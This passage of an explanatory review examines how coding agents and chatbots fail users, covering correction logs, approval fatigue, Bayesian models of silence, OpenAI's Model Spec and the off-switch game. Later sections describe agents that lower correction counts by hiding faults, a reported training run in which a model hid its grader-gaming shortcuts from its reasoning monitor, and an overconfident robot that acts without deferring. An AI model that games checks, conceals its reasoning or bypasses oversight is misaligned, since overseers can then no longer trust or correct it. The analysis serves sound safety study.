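The records also miss some of the worst failures, because a session may never enter the dataset if the developer abandons the agent's work entirely. Baumann and colleagues had a model rate each session's success and got an average of 73 out of 100. They calculate that if a fifth of all sessions were missing and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 59.

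### Complaints are a selective record of faults

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines failures that developers complained about or corrected in their messages. It uses 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an early release of SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent. A language model identified 29,896 possible episodes in which the agent departed from the developer's instructions or intentions. A second check kept the 16,118 that the conversation supported, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of these to be genuine.

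The agent violated an explicit constraint in 38% of episodes, misread the developer's intent in 27%, and produced faulty code in 18%. An episode could belong to more than one category. This ranking reflects which mistakes developers mention as well as which ones agents make. Tang and colleagues excluded cases where a developer silently rejected the work or edited the code directly, because the conversation contained no evidence of them. They note that minor coding errors are especially likely to be missing, since developers can fix them without mentioning them.

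The records show a resolution in 9.33% of episodes. The true share may be higher, because developers who get what they need often move on without confirming it. In 91% of the visible resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in only 3% it corrected itself. Self-correction looks rarer than it is because the data leave out cases where the agent noticed and fixed its own mistake before the developer commented.

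Developers took over in 5.5% of the resolved cases. Takeovers were most common, at 13%, when the agent had done more than the developer asked. Tang and colleagues think this is because undoing the extra work is easier than describing what to undo. Takeovers made up 7% of resolutions in code editors, where the developer can change the text directly, and 3% in command-line tools. The effort-limited reading would predict both results, although the editor and command-line groups also used different agents for different tasks.

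The failure rate depends heavily on what researchers count. In the command-line sessions, about 70% of which came from SWE-chat, Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 user turns. They cite a pushback rate of 41% from the early SWE-chat release. Both figures can be right, because one episode can include several messages of pushback and the evidence check removed nearly half of the candidates. A learner that counted each message of pushback as a separate fault would find far more faults than one that counted episodes.

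### Do agents ask more often than users interrupt?

An agent can reduce the need for corrections by asking before it makes a mistake. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In SWE-chat, however, Claude Code asked in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, while users interrupted in 4.5% (3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote). Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising but do not explain it.

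The interruption rates are similar in the two studies and, if anything, lower in SWE-chat, so the disagreement must come mainly from the number of questions. The most likely reason is that the studies defined questions differently. Baumann and colleagues appear to have counted uses of a tool that presents the user with a question and a set of options. Anthropic had Claude interpret why the agent stopped, and the reasons include offering a choice of approaches and requesting a password or approval. If the agent ended an ordinary message with "Which of these would you prefer?", Anthropic's method could count it as a question, but a count of tool uses would miss it.

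The kind of work also affects how often agents ask. In SWE-chat, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns after requests to write or connect code, but in 2.7% of turns after requests to explain or test it. Anthropic's data cover Claude Code users in general in late 2025 and early 2026. SWE-chat covers open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions between January and September 2026, and about 16% of its sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool. Differences in tasks, users and agent versions could all contribute to the gap between the two sources. Applying both definitions of a question to the same sessions would show how much of the gap comes from the definitions.

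### Approving without looking

Users have to answer a permission prompt before the agent can act, so their answers should show something about what they accept. The answers may show less when people see many prompts and stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. It reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

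Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To measure attention more directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. At one point in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

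Approval is therefore weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose 10% of commands are dangerous and people approve 97% of the safe ones. If they also approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, an approval raises the probability that a command is safe only from 90% to 91%.

This is one of the few experiments that come close to measuring an attention rate, but some testers may have read the command and approved it anyway, since they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Developers protecting their own data might be more careful. Anthropic also used the results to support a product change, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

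Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Similarly, in SWE-chat, finishing a plan and asking to begin work was the agent's last recorded step in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it makes up only 0.1% of all the agent's tool calls. If SWE-chat's logs record a rejected plan as an interruption, the two findings may partly describe the same behavior.

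A one-sentence correction to a plan can prevent an hour of unwanted work. Plans also contain more decisions that a person might disagree with than a typical command does. Either could lead people to correct plans more often than commands, but we can't separate the two effects using these records, because nobody varied the effort of correcting a plan while keeping its contents the same.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve some of its actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of agent action this way. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%, not significantly lower than for everyone else. However, developers who inspected line-by-line summaries of changes were more cautious about some actions, including reading passwords and running destructive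 commands. A person's attention rate for code would therefore be a poor guide to how closely they check commands.

The automated check became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. Anthropic's February figures for automatic approval predate this change. In newer sessions, an action may go ahead without a prompt to the user because software classified it as safe. Counting such actions as accepted by the user would mistake the software's classification for the user's judgment.

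### Failures that users don't report

Conversations with chatbots contain even less feedback than coding sessions. In Potts and Sudhof's study of 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, only 12% of failures were fully visible in what the user wrote. Another 9% involved both visible and invisible failures. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often test an answer and are more likely to recognize a mistake. The coding records may therefore overstate how often people in other fields report faults.

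Potts and Sudhof use the term "silent mismatch" for a common kind of silent failure in which the AI pursues a different goal from the user's but produces something plausible enough that nobody comments. These mismatches were closely associated with creative writing. If a user asks for a sad story and gets a merely sentimental one, the conversation may end without any sign that the AI misunderstood.

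How much a user's silence reveals also depends on the user. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model rate how skillfully people used ChatGPT in a second set of conversations. They removed two large groups of unusual conversations and focused on the remaining 20,969. The most fluent users had failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent. The most fluent users also attempted harder tasks, and 59% of their failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least fluent.

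A failure is therefore much more likely to draw a response from a fluent user. But fluent users also encounter many more failures, so their conversations without complaints are no more likely to have gone well. For the most fluent group, 22% of failures were fully invisible, which is about 14% of all their conversations, and another 36% of their conversations contained no failure. About 28% of their conversations with no visible sign of trouble therefore contained a failure, compared with about 21% for the least fluent group. A program that treated silence from skilled users as stronger evidence of success could be adjusting in the wrong direction.

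The method may account for part of the difference in visibility, because the model rated fluency from the same conversations. It counted refining an answer as a sign of fluency and passively accepting one as a sign against it, so people who pointed out failures were more likely to be rated highly. A separate test of skill would show more clearly whether skilled users report more of the failures they encounter.

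These figures also rely on a language model to judge whether something went wrong. Without access to the user's goal, the model might count a failure where the user was satisfied, or miss one that only the user would recognize. The conversations date from 2023 to mid-2025, and newer models fail less often. In Potts and Sudhof's earlier test on single questions, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%.

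### What the logs leave out

None of these records shows what the person noticed, and the length of a pause isn't enough to determine it. Baumann and colleagues excluded pauses of more than two minutes when they calculated session length. That is reasonable for estimating working time, but it also removes periods when a developer may have been reading most carefully. Tracking which files the person opened would help, although people can open a file without reading it.

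The records also don't show how much effort a correction took. Baumann and colleagues measured users' effort as characters typed per line of committed code, which they acknowledge leaves out reading, reviewing and planning. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of developers rated understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written as very or extremely demanding. The length of a correction may not reflect the effort behind it, since a user may review code for half an hour before typing one word, or dictate a long complaint in a minute.

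The records also don't usually show which faults people knowingly accepted. If a developer commits code with a security flaw and doesn't comment on it, the log is the same whether they missed the flaw or chose to leave it. A remark such as "good enough for now" would at least show that the developer knew the work was imperfect, but none of these studies reports how often developers make such remarks.

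## Deciding what to change, what to leave and when to ask

An assistant has to write the next draft without knowing what its user noticed in the last one. If the user left a fault uncorrected, the assistant can repeat it, fix it or ask about it. The assistant can only estimate from the log how likely the fault is to matter, but that estimate is enough to choose among these options if the assistant also has some idea of how carefully the user reads.

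### What an uncorrected fault shows

Suppose a draft contains a fault, and that before the user reviews it there is a 50% chance that it matters to them. A user who notices the fault corrects it with probability 0.9 if it matters and 0.05 if it doesn't. With an attention rate of $a$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{matters} \mid \text{uncorrected}) = \frac{1-0.9a}{(1-0.9a)+(1-0.05a)}$$

If the user reads attentively, with $a = 0.9$, an uncorrected fault has a 17% chance of mattering. If they skim, with $a = 0.3$, the chance is 43%, not much lower than before the review. A corrected fault has a 95% chance of mattering either way, because the attention rate cancels out. A program that doesn't know how closely the user read can therefore learn from corrections, but not much from their absence.

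If the program can't determine which kind of review took place and assigns both equal probability, it can use the average rate of 0.6, which gives 32%.

Averaging users' chances of noticing a fault is only safe when judging a single uncorrected fault. Suppose a user leaves the same kind of fault uncorrected in ten drafts. If they have an independent 30% chance of noticing it each time, the probability that it matters to them falls to 5%. But if 30% of users always notice this kind of fault and the other 70% never do, the probability is still 44% after ten drafts, because the user is probably one of those who never notice it. In that case, a program that assumed independent chances would be almost certain that the fault was harmless, even though the ten drafts are only weak evidence of that.

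The formula also assumes that people notice important and unimportant faults equally often. If they notice 90% of the faults that matter and 30% of the rest, an uncorrected fault has a 16% chance of mattering. If the rates are reversed, as they might be when security flaws are hidden and typos are obvious, the chance is 43%. These results are nearly the same as the earlier ones, so we need to measure how often people notice the faults that matter. Corrections are slightly less reliable evidence in the reversed case, where a corrected fault has an 86% chance of mattering.

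That rate is hard to guess from other facts about a person, including whether they know of the risks. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that those who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved agents' actions without close review more often than those who didn't.

The effort needed to make a correction also matters, even when the user is paying close attention. The user in the client report saw the badly organized section but didn't have an hour to fix it. If people correct a fault like that only 20% of the time when it matters, an attentive review that leaves it uncorrected lowers the probability that it matters only to 46%.

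### Comparing the costs

The assistant can now compare its options for the next draft. Suppose the penalty is 10 for repeating a fault that matters, 6 for making a needless change and 2 for asking a question. If $p$ is the probability that the fault matters, the average penalty is $10p$ for leaving it and $6(1-p)$ for changing it.

| What happened to the fault last time | Chance that it matters | Leave | Change | Ask |
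|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user left it after an attentive review | 17% | 1.7 | 5.0 | 2 |
| The user left it after a hurried review | 43% | 4.3 | 3.4 | 2 |
| The user corrected it | 95% | 9.5 | 0.3 | 2 |

The assistant should leave the fault if the user reviewed the work attentively, ask if the review was hurried, and change it if the user has corrected it before. Treating silence as approval would be the worst choice after a hurried review.

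With these numbers, leaving something alone is best when the probability that it is a fault is below 20%, changing it is best above 67%, and asking is best in between. If the person didn't correct it, that probability falls below 20% only when the attention rate is at least 85%. Few people in the studies so far seem to have been that attentive, apart from those whose only task was to watch a robot.

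Asking a question has a loss of 2 only if the answer is right. After a hurried review, asking stops being the best option once about 19% of the answers are wrong, because changing the fault then has a lower expected loss. A user who no longer reads permission prompts could easily be wrong that often, so asking more often can make each answer less useful.

However, an answer may be useful more than once. After an attentive review, leaving the fault adds a loss of 1.7 per draft, while asking a question adds a loss of 2. If the answer applies to two drafts, asking once is better, with a total loss of 2 instead of 3.4. Wu and colleagues describe a related trade-off for coding agents, where a question interrupts the developer but work built on a wrong assumption may need fixing later. An agent therefore has more reason to ask before working alone for an hour than before changing a sentence.

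Making changes easy to undo also reduces the loss. Developers in the survey were asked what would make them grant agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses mentioned actions that were limited or easy to observe or reverse. If the loss from undoing a needless change is 1 instead of 6, the loss from changing the fault after a hurried review is only about 0.6, and the assistant needn't ask.

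But users can only undo a change they notice. If a user notices 30% of changes, the loss is 1 when they notice an unwanted change and the full 6 when they don't, which raises the average loss from changing the fault to 2.6. Asking is then better again, unless the assistant lists its changes where the user will see them.

### What OpenAI tells its models to infer

In this calculation, a high enough probability can justify a change the user never requested. Whether a model should act on such an inference depends partly on who gets to decide. OpenAI addresses this question in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave.

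OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions don't cover every situation. Under the revised Spec, instructions are usually the clearest signal of what a person values, but not the only one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers what models should infer from conversations, memories and other context.

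This is close to the effort-limited reading because it treats what a person writes as evidence of a goal they have only partly expressed. OpenAI similarly warns against models that follow instructions only literally or optimize for immediate approval, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", since the model would be replacing the person's judgment with its own.

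OpenAI says a model can predict what someone would choose on reflection but shouldn't treat the prediction as their decision. In its example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but the user decides whether to send the email.

This favors suggesting a better structure for the badly organized section over silently rewriting it, even if the assistant is 80% sure that the user would prefer the change. Under the cost table, the assistant would rewrite the section at that probability, because the table counts only the results and not who made the decision. A designer could account for who decides by raising the table's value for a needless change. Raising it from 6 to 20 would mean the assistant had to be 90% sure before making a change without asking.

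The Spec doesn't provide such numbers. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model facing an ambiguous request should cover the plausible meanings if it can, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. He also criticizes many of the new examples because their considerations all support the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. The hurried review is such a conflict, because the user's silence favors leaving the fault and the consequences of being wrong favor changing it.

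### How far a correction should reach

A user who corrects a draft may want the change applied only to that draft, to everything for one client, or everywhere. The edit looks the same in each case. In tests of CIPHER, applying one inferred preference to every summary led to more editing than learning nothing, so choosing too broad a scope can be worse than ignoring the correction.

Suppose a user deletes a joke from a report for one client. The initial probabilities are 50% that the joke was wrong only for that report, 30% that this client should never get jokes, and 20% that nobody should. The user then deletes a joke from the next report for the same client. With the earlier correction rates of 0.9 and 0.05, the probabilities become 5%, 57% and 38%.

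The second deletion has nearly ruled out a one-off objection, but it can't separate a rule about the client from a rule about everyone. For that, the assistant needs a report for another client. Suppose that report also contains a joke and the user leaves it in:

| Scope of the rule | Before the other client's report | The user read it attentively | The user skimmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| That one report | 5% | 8% | 6% |
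| That client | 57% | 82% | 63% |
| Everyone | 38% | 11% | 31% |

A program that ignored attention could therefore get the scope of a rule wrong as well as its content.

A rule that is too broad can also keep the assistant from learning that it is wrong. If the assistant drops jokes for everyone after the first deletion, it will never produce a report with a joke the user would have kept. The user would have to notice that a joke was missing, which is harder than noticing one that shouldn't be there. A rule that is too narrow keeps producing the same fault, so the user has repeated chances to correct it. This is a good reason to start with a narrow rule and widen it as evidence comes in from other settings.

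The drawback of starting narrow is that the user has to repeat the correction. They may stop correcting the assistant because they think it doesn't learn, and their silence would then look like acceptance. After the second deletion, the assistant should probably ask, "Should I leave jokes out for this client, or for everyone?" The answer would apply to many later reports, and choosing between two options takes less effort than writing a rule.

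A rule may also need to expire. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to sort coding sessions by the user's style. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who makes detailed corrections while keeping the same goal. Users redirected their goal partway through in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and in 8.0% of the others. Because such changes were rare, the data give some support for applying a correction until the session ends. But a session lasts hours at most, and the labels don't show whether the same developer would want the same thing next month.

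According to Mowshowitz's summary, the Spec advises models to use a person's history without overgeneralizing from it, letting it override the details of a request, or revealing private information. It also advises them to apply that history silently or naturally where possible. Silence makes sense for a settled preference, such as a dislike of jokes in emails, because few people want to be reminded of it every time. But if an assistant silently applies a rule it inferred from one or two edits, the user loses an easy chance to correct it. The assistant could mention a new rule only the first time it applies it.

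### When the person presses stop

A person who interrupts a machine may want it to stop before it has worked out why. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this situation with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot is uncertain how much the person values the action, so the person's choice gives it useful information.

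Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person always judges correctly, they will allow the action if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. A robot whose goal is the best result for the person therefore has a reason to let them switch it off.

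Real overseers make mistakes. If the person misses half of the bad cases, waiting is worth 6 − 2 = 4, which is still better than acting alone. This kind of mistake can never make waiting worse than acting alone, because an overseer who misses every bad case lets the robot do what it would have done anyway.

Stopping good actions is the more damaging mistake for this argument. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is good, $f$ the share of good actions the person stops, and $m$ the share of bad actions they miss. Waiting is then worth

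$$10\,[\,p(1-f) - (1-p)m\,]$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $m = 0.5$, waiting is worse than acting if the person stops more than a third of good actions. Waiting also takes the person's time. If we subtract 2 for that time, as we did for a question earlier, waiting for someone who misses half of the bad cases has no advantage over acting.

The results on permission prompts suggest that the benefit can be small. The paid testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and users in general reject about 3% of prompts. With those figures for $m$ and $f$, waiting is worth 2.4, barely more than acting alone, even before subtracting the user's time. For tired users, an automated check on dangerous commands could be worth more than another prompt.

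Another objection is that an overconfident robot may not defer when it should. Suppose it believes that an action is good with probability 0.95, and that the person fails to stop half of the bad actions and stops 5% of the good ones. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth about 8.8, so it acts. But if the true probability is still 0.6, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 3.7. The robot's overconfidence leads it to act without waiting for the person, who could have caught the mistake.

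Learning from corrections can produce this mistake. In the earlier example, a program that was wrong about why a user had left ten faults alone estimated a 5% probability that they mattered, when it should have estimated 44%. The program lost the uncertainty that would have led it to wait for the user, although the user had told it almost nothing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive deference from the robot's uncertainty, so the deference is only as reliable as the robot's beliefs. OpenAI's new Spec instead requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, to make their actions easy to follow, and to report any disagreement with a decision. A model with this rule would sometimes stop when carrying on was better. In the last example, the confident robot would expect to lose 0.2 by waiting but would actually gain 1.7, so the rule risks a small loss to protect against misplaced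 confidence.

An agent should stop promptly when someone interrupts it, whatever the reason, but it shouldn't assume that its last action was a mistake. Some of the people who interrupted Claude Code, for example, apparently had no complaint about its work. If the reason affects what the agent will do next time, it can ask once it has stopped.

### The case for counting corrections

A developer who wants to improve an assistant might reward it for needing fewer corrections. Corrections are easy to count, users would rather not make them, and some evidence suggests that their number also tracks the quality of an agent's work.

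*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 tasks, 48 of them from SWE-chat, out of 11,260 recorded coding sessions and had seven models attempt each task twice. A language model stood in for the original developer. After every agent turn, it read a summary of the agent's work and either stayed silent or sent a message based on what the real developer had wanted. Each explicit correction counted as 1 and each hint as 0.2.

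| Model | Runs that passed | Corrections per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Models that performed better needed fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92 between performance and corrections. Without the weakest model, the correlation is about −0.81. The number of corrections is too coarse a measure to rank similar models. Among the four with pass rates from 52% to 58%, the two that passed more often needed slightly more correction.

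The relationship is so clear partly because the corrector is simulated. It checks in after every turn and keeps correcting however long the session runs, so an agent can't reduce the count by outlasting it. Human judges asked to pick the real developer from pairs of sessions chose the simulated one 46% of the time, close to chance. This is good evidence that the simulated messages are realistic, but not that the simulator overlooks the same faults as a person. The simulator also can't interrupt the agent or edit files, and the tasks have clear goals and measurable outcomes.

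SWE-Together reports corrections separately from its correctness score. The original sessions show why the separate score is necessary. Of the 93 recorded solutions that the researchers could score, 20 fell below the pass mark. Many of the unmet goals were things a code change can't show, such as answering a follow-up question. But in at least one session, the developer ended up with several fixes while the main bug remained, which a count of corrections would have missed.

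*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that watches a coding agent and, when the agent seems to be going wrong, sends it guidance that the user doesn't see. A test at Meta switched the program on for half of the traffic for 15 days. In that half, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session, and the share of the agent's tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%.

In a separate comparison, the program's own detector found misbehavior in 15.1% of checks when guidance was on and 18.6% when it was off, so fewer interventions probably reflected better behavior, at least by the detector's standard. The study doesn't report whether the finished code was better.

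Nanda and colleagues also found that keeping the number of user turns low can conflict with good supervision. When an agent had drifted from its instructions, the guidance sometimes led it to stop and consult the user. They considered these interventions justified but called the extra user turns "not ideal". Training an agent to minimize user turns would discourage these questions along with the unnecessary ones.

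### What happens when the count becomes a target

SWE-Together used the count to compare models, which is safer than training on it. Training favors anything that lowers the count, including changes that leave the user worse off.

Suppose an assistant makes ten faults that matter, and the user has a 90% chance of noticing each one and a 90% chance of correcting each one they notice. The user will make about eight corrections. If the assistant made half as many faults, the user would make about four. If it made the same ten faults but the user had only a 30% chance of noticing each, the user would make fewer than three. Judged only by the number of corrections, hiding the faults would look better than halving them.

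Making faults harder to fix would also reduce the number of corrections. An agent might spread a change over forty files, or show nothing until it has finished, by which point fixing an early mistake means redoing the work that followed. Either would raise the intervention threshold, so the user would leave some faults they would otherwise have corrected. The agent need not intend to deceive, because training would reinforce these habits whenever they happened to reduce corrections.

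No study described here has trained an agent on correction counts and measured whether its faults became harder to see. The nearest evidence is an accident at Google involving a different signal. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of satisfying the grader without properly doing the task, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

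Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

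If the 26% rise is a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, the shortcuts the model mentioned fell by about 10% while the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that the model was improving.

The analogy with corrections is imperfect. The model wrote the reasoning itself, so training could change that signal directly, but an agent can lower a correction count only by influencing a person. The count is therefore probably harder to distort. It is also harder to check, because an assistant's developer may have no independent record of the faults a user missed, whereas Google could examine the solutions for shortcuts. The run was also small and not part of any production model.

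A developer can still use correction counts if something else measures the faults. For example, paid reviewers could closely examine a random sample of finished work, including work that users accepted without changes. If corrections fall but the reviewers find as many faults as before, users are missing or tolerating more of them.

Planted errors can help to show whether a user left something uncorrected because they accepted it or because they missed it. With the user's consent, a developer could add a few harmless but obvious errors to some drafts and remove any that remained before the user sent the draft. A user who catches three out of ten probably notices about 30% of errors of that kind. The developer would need to measure the rate again for other kinds of error, and users who know about the test may read more carefully than usual.
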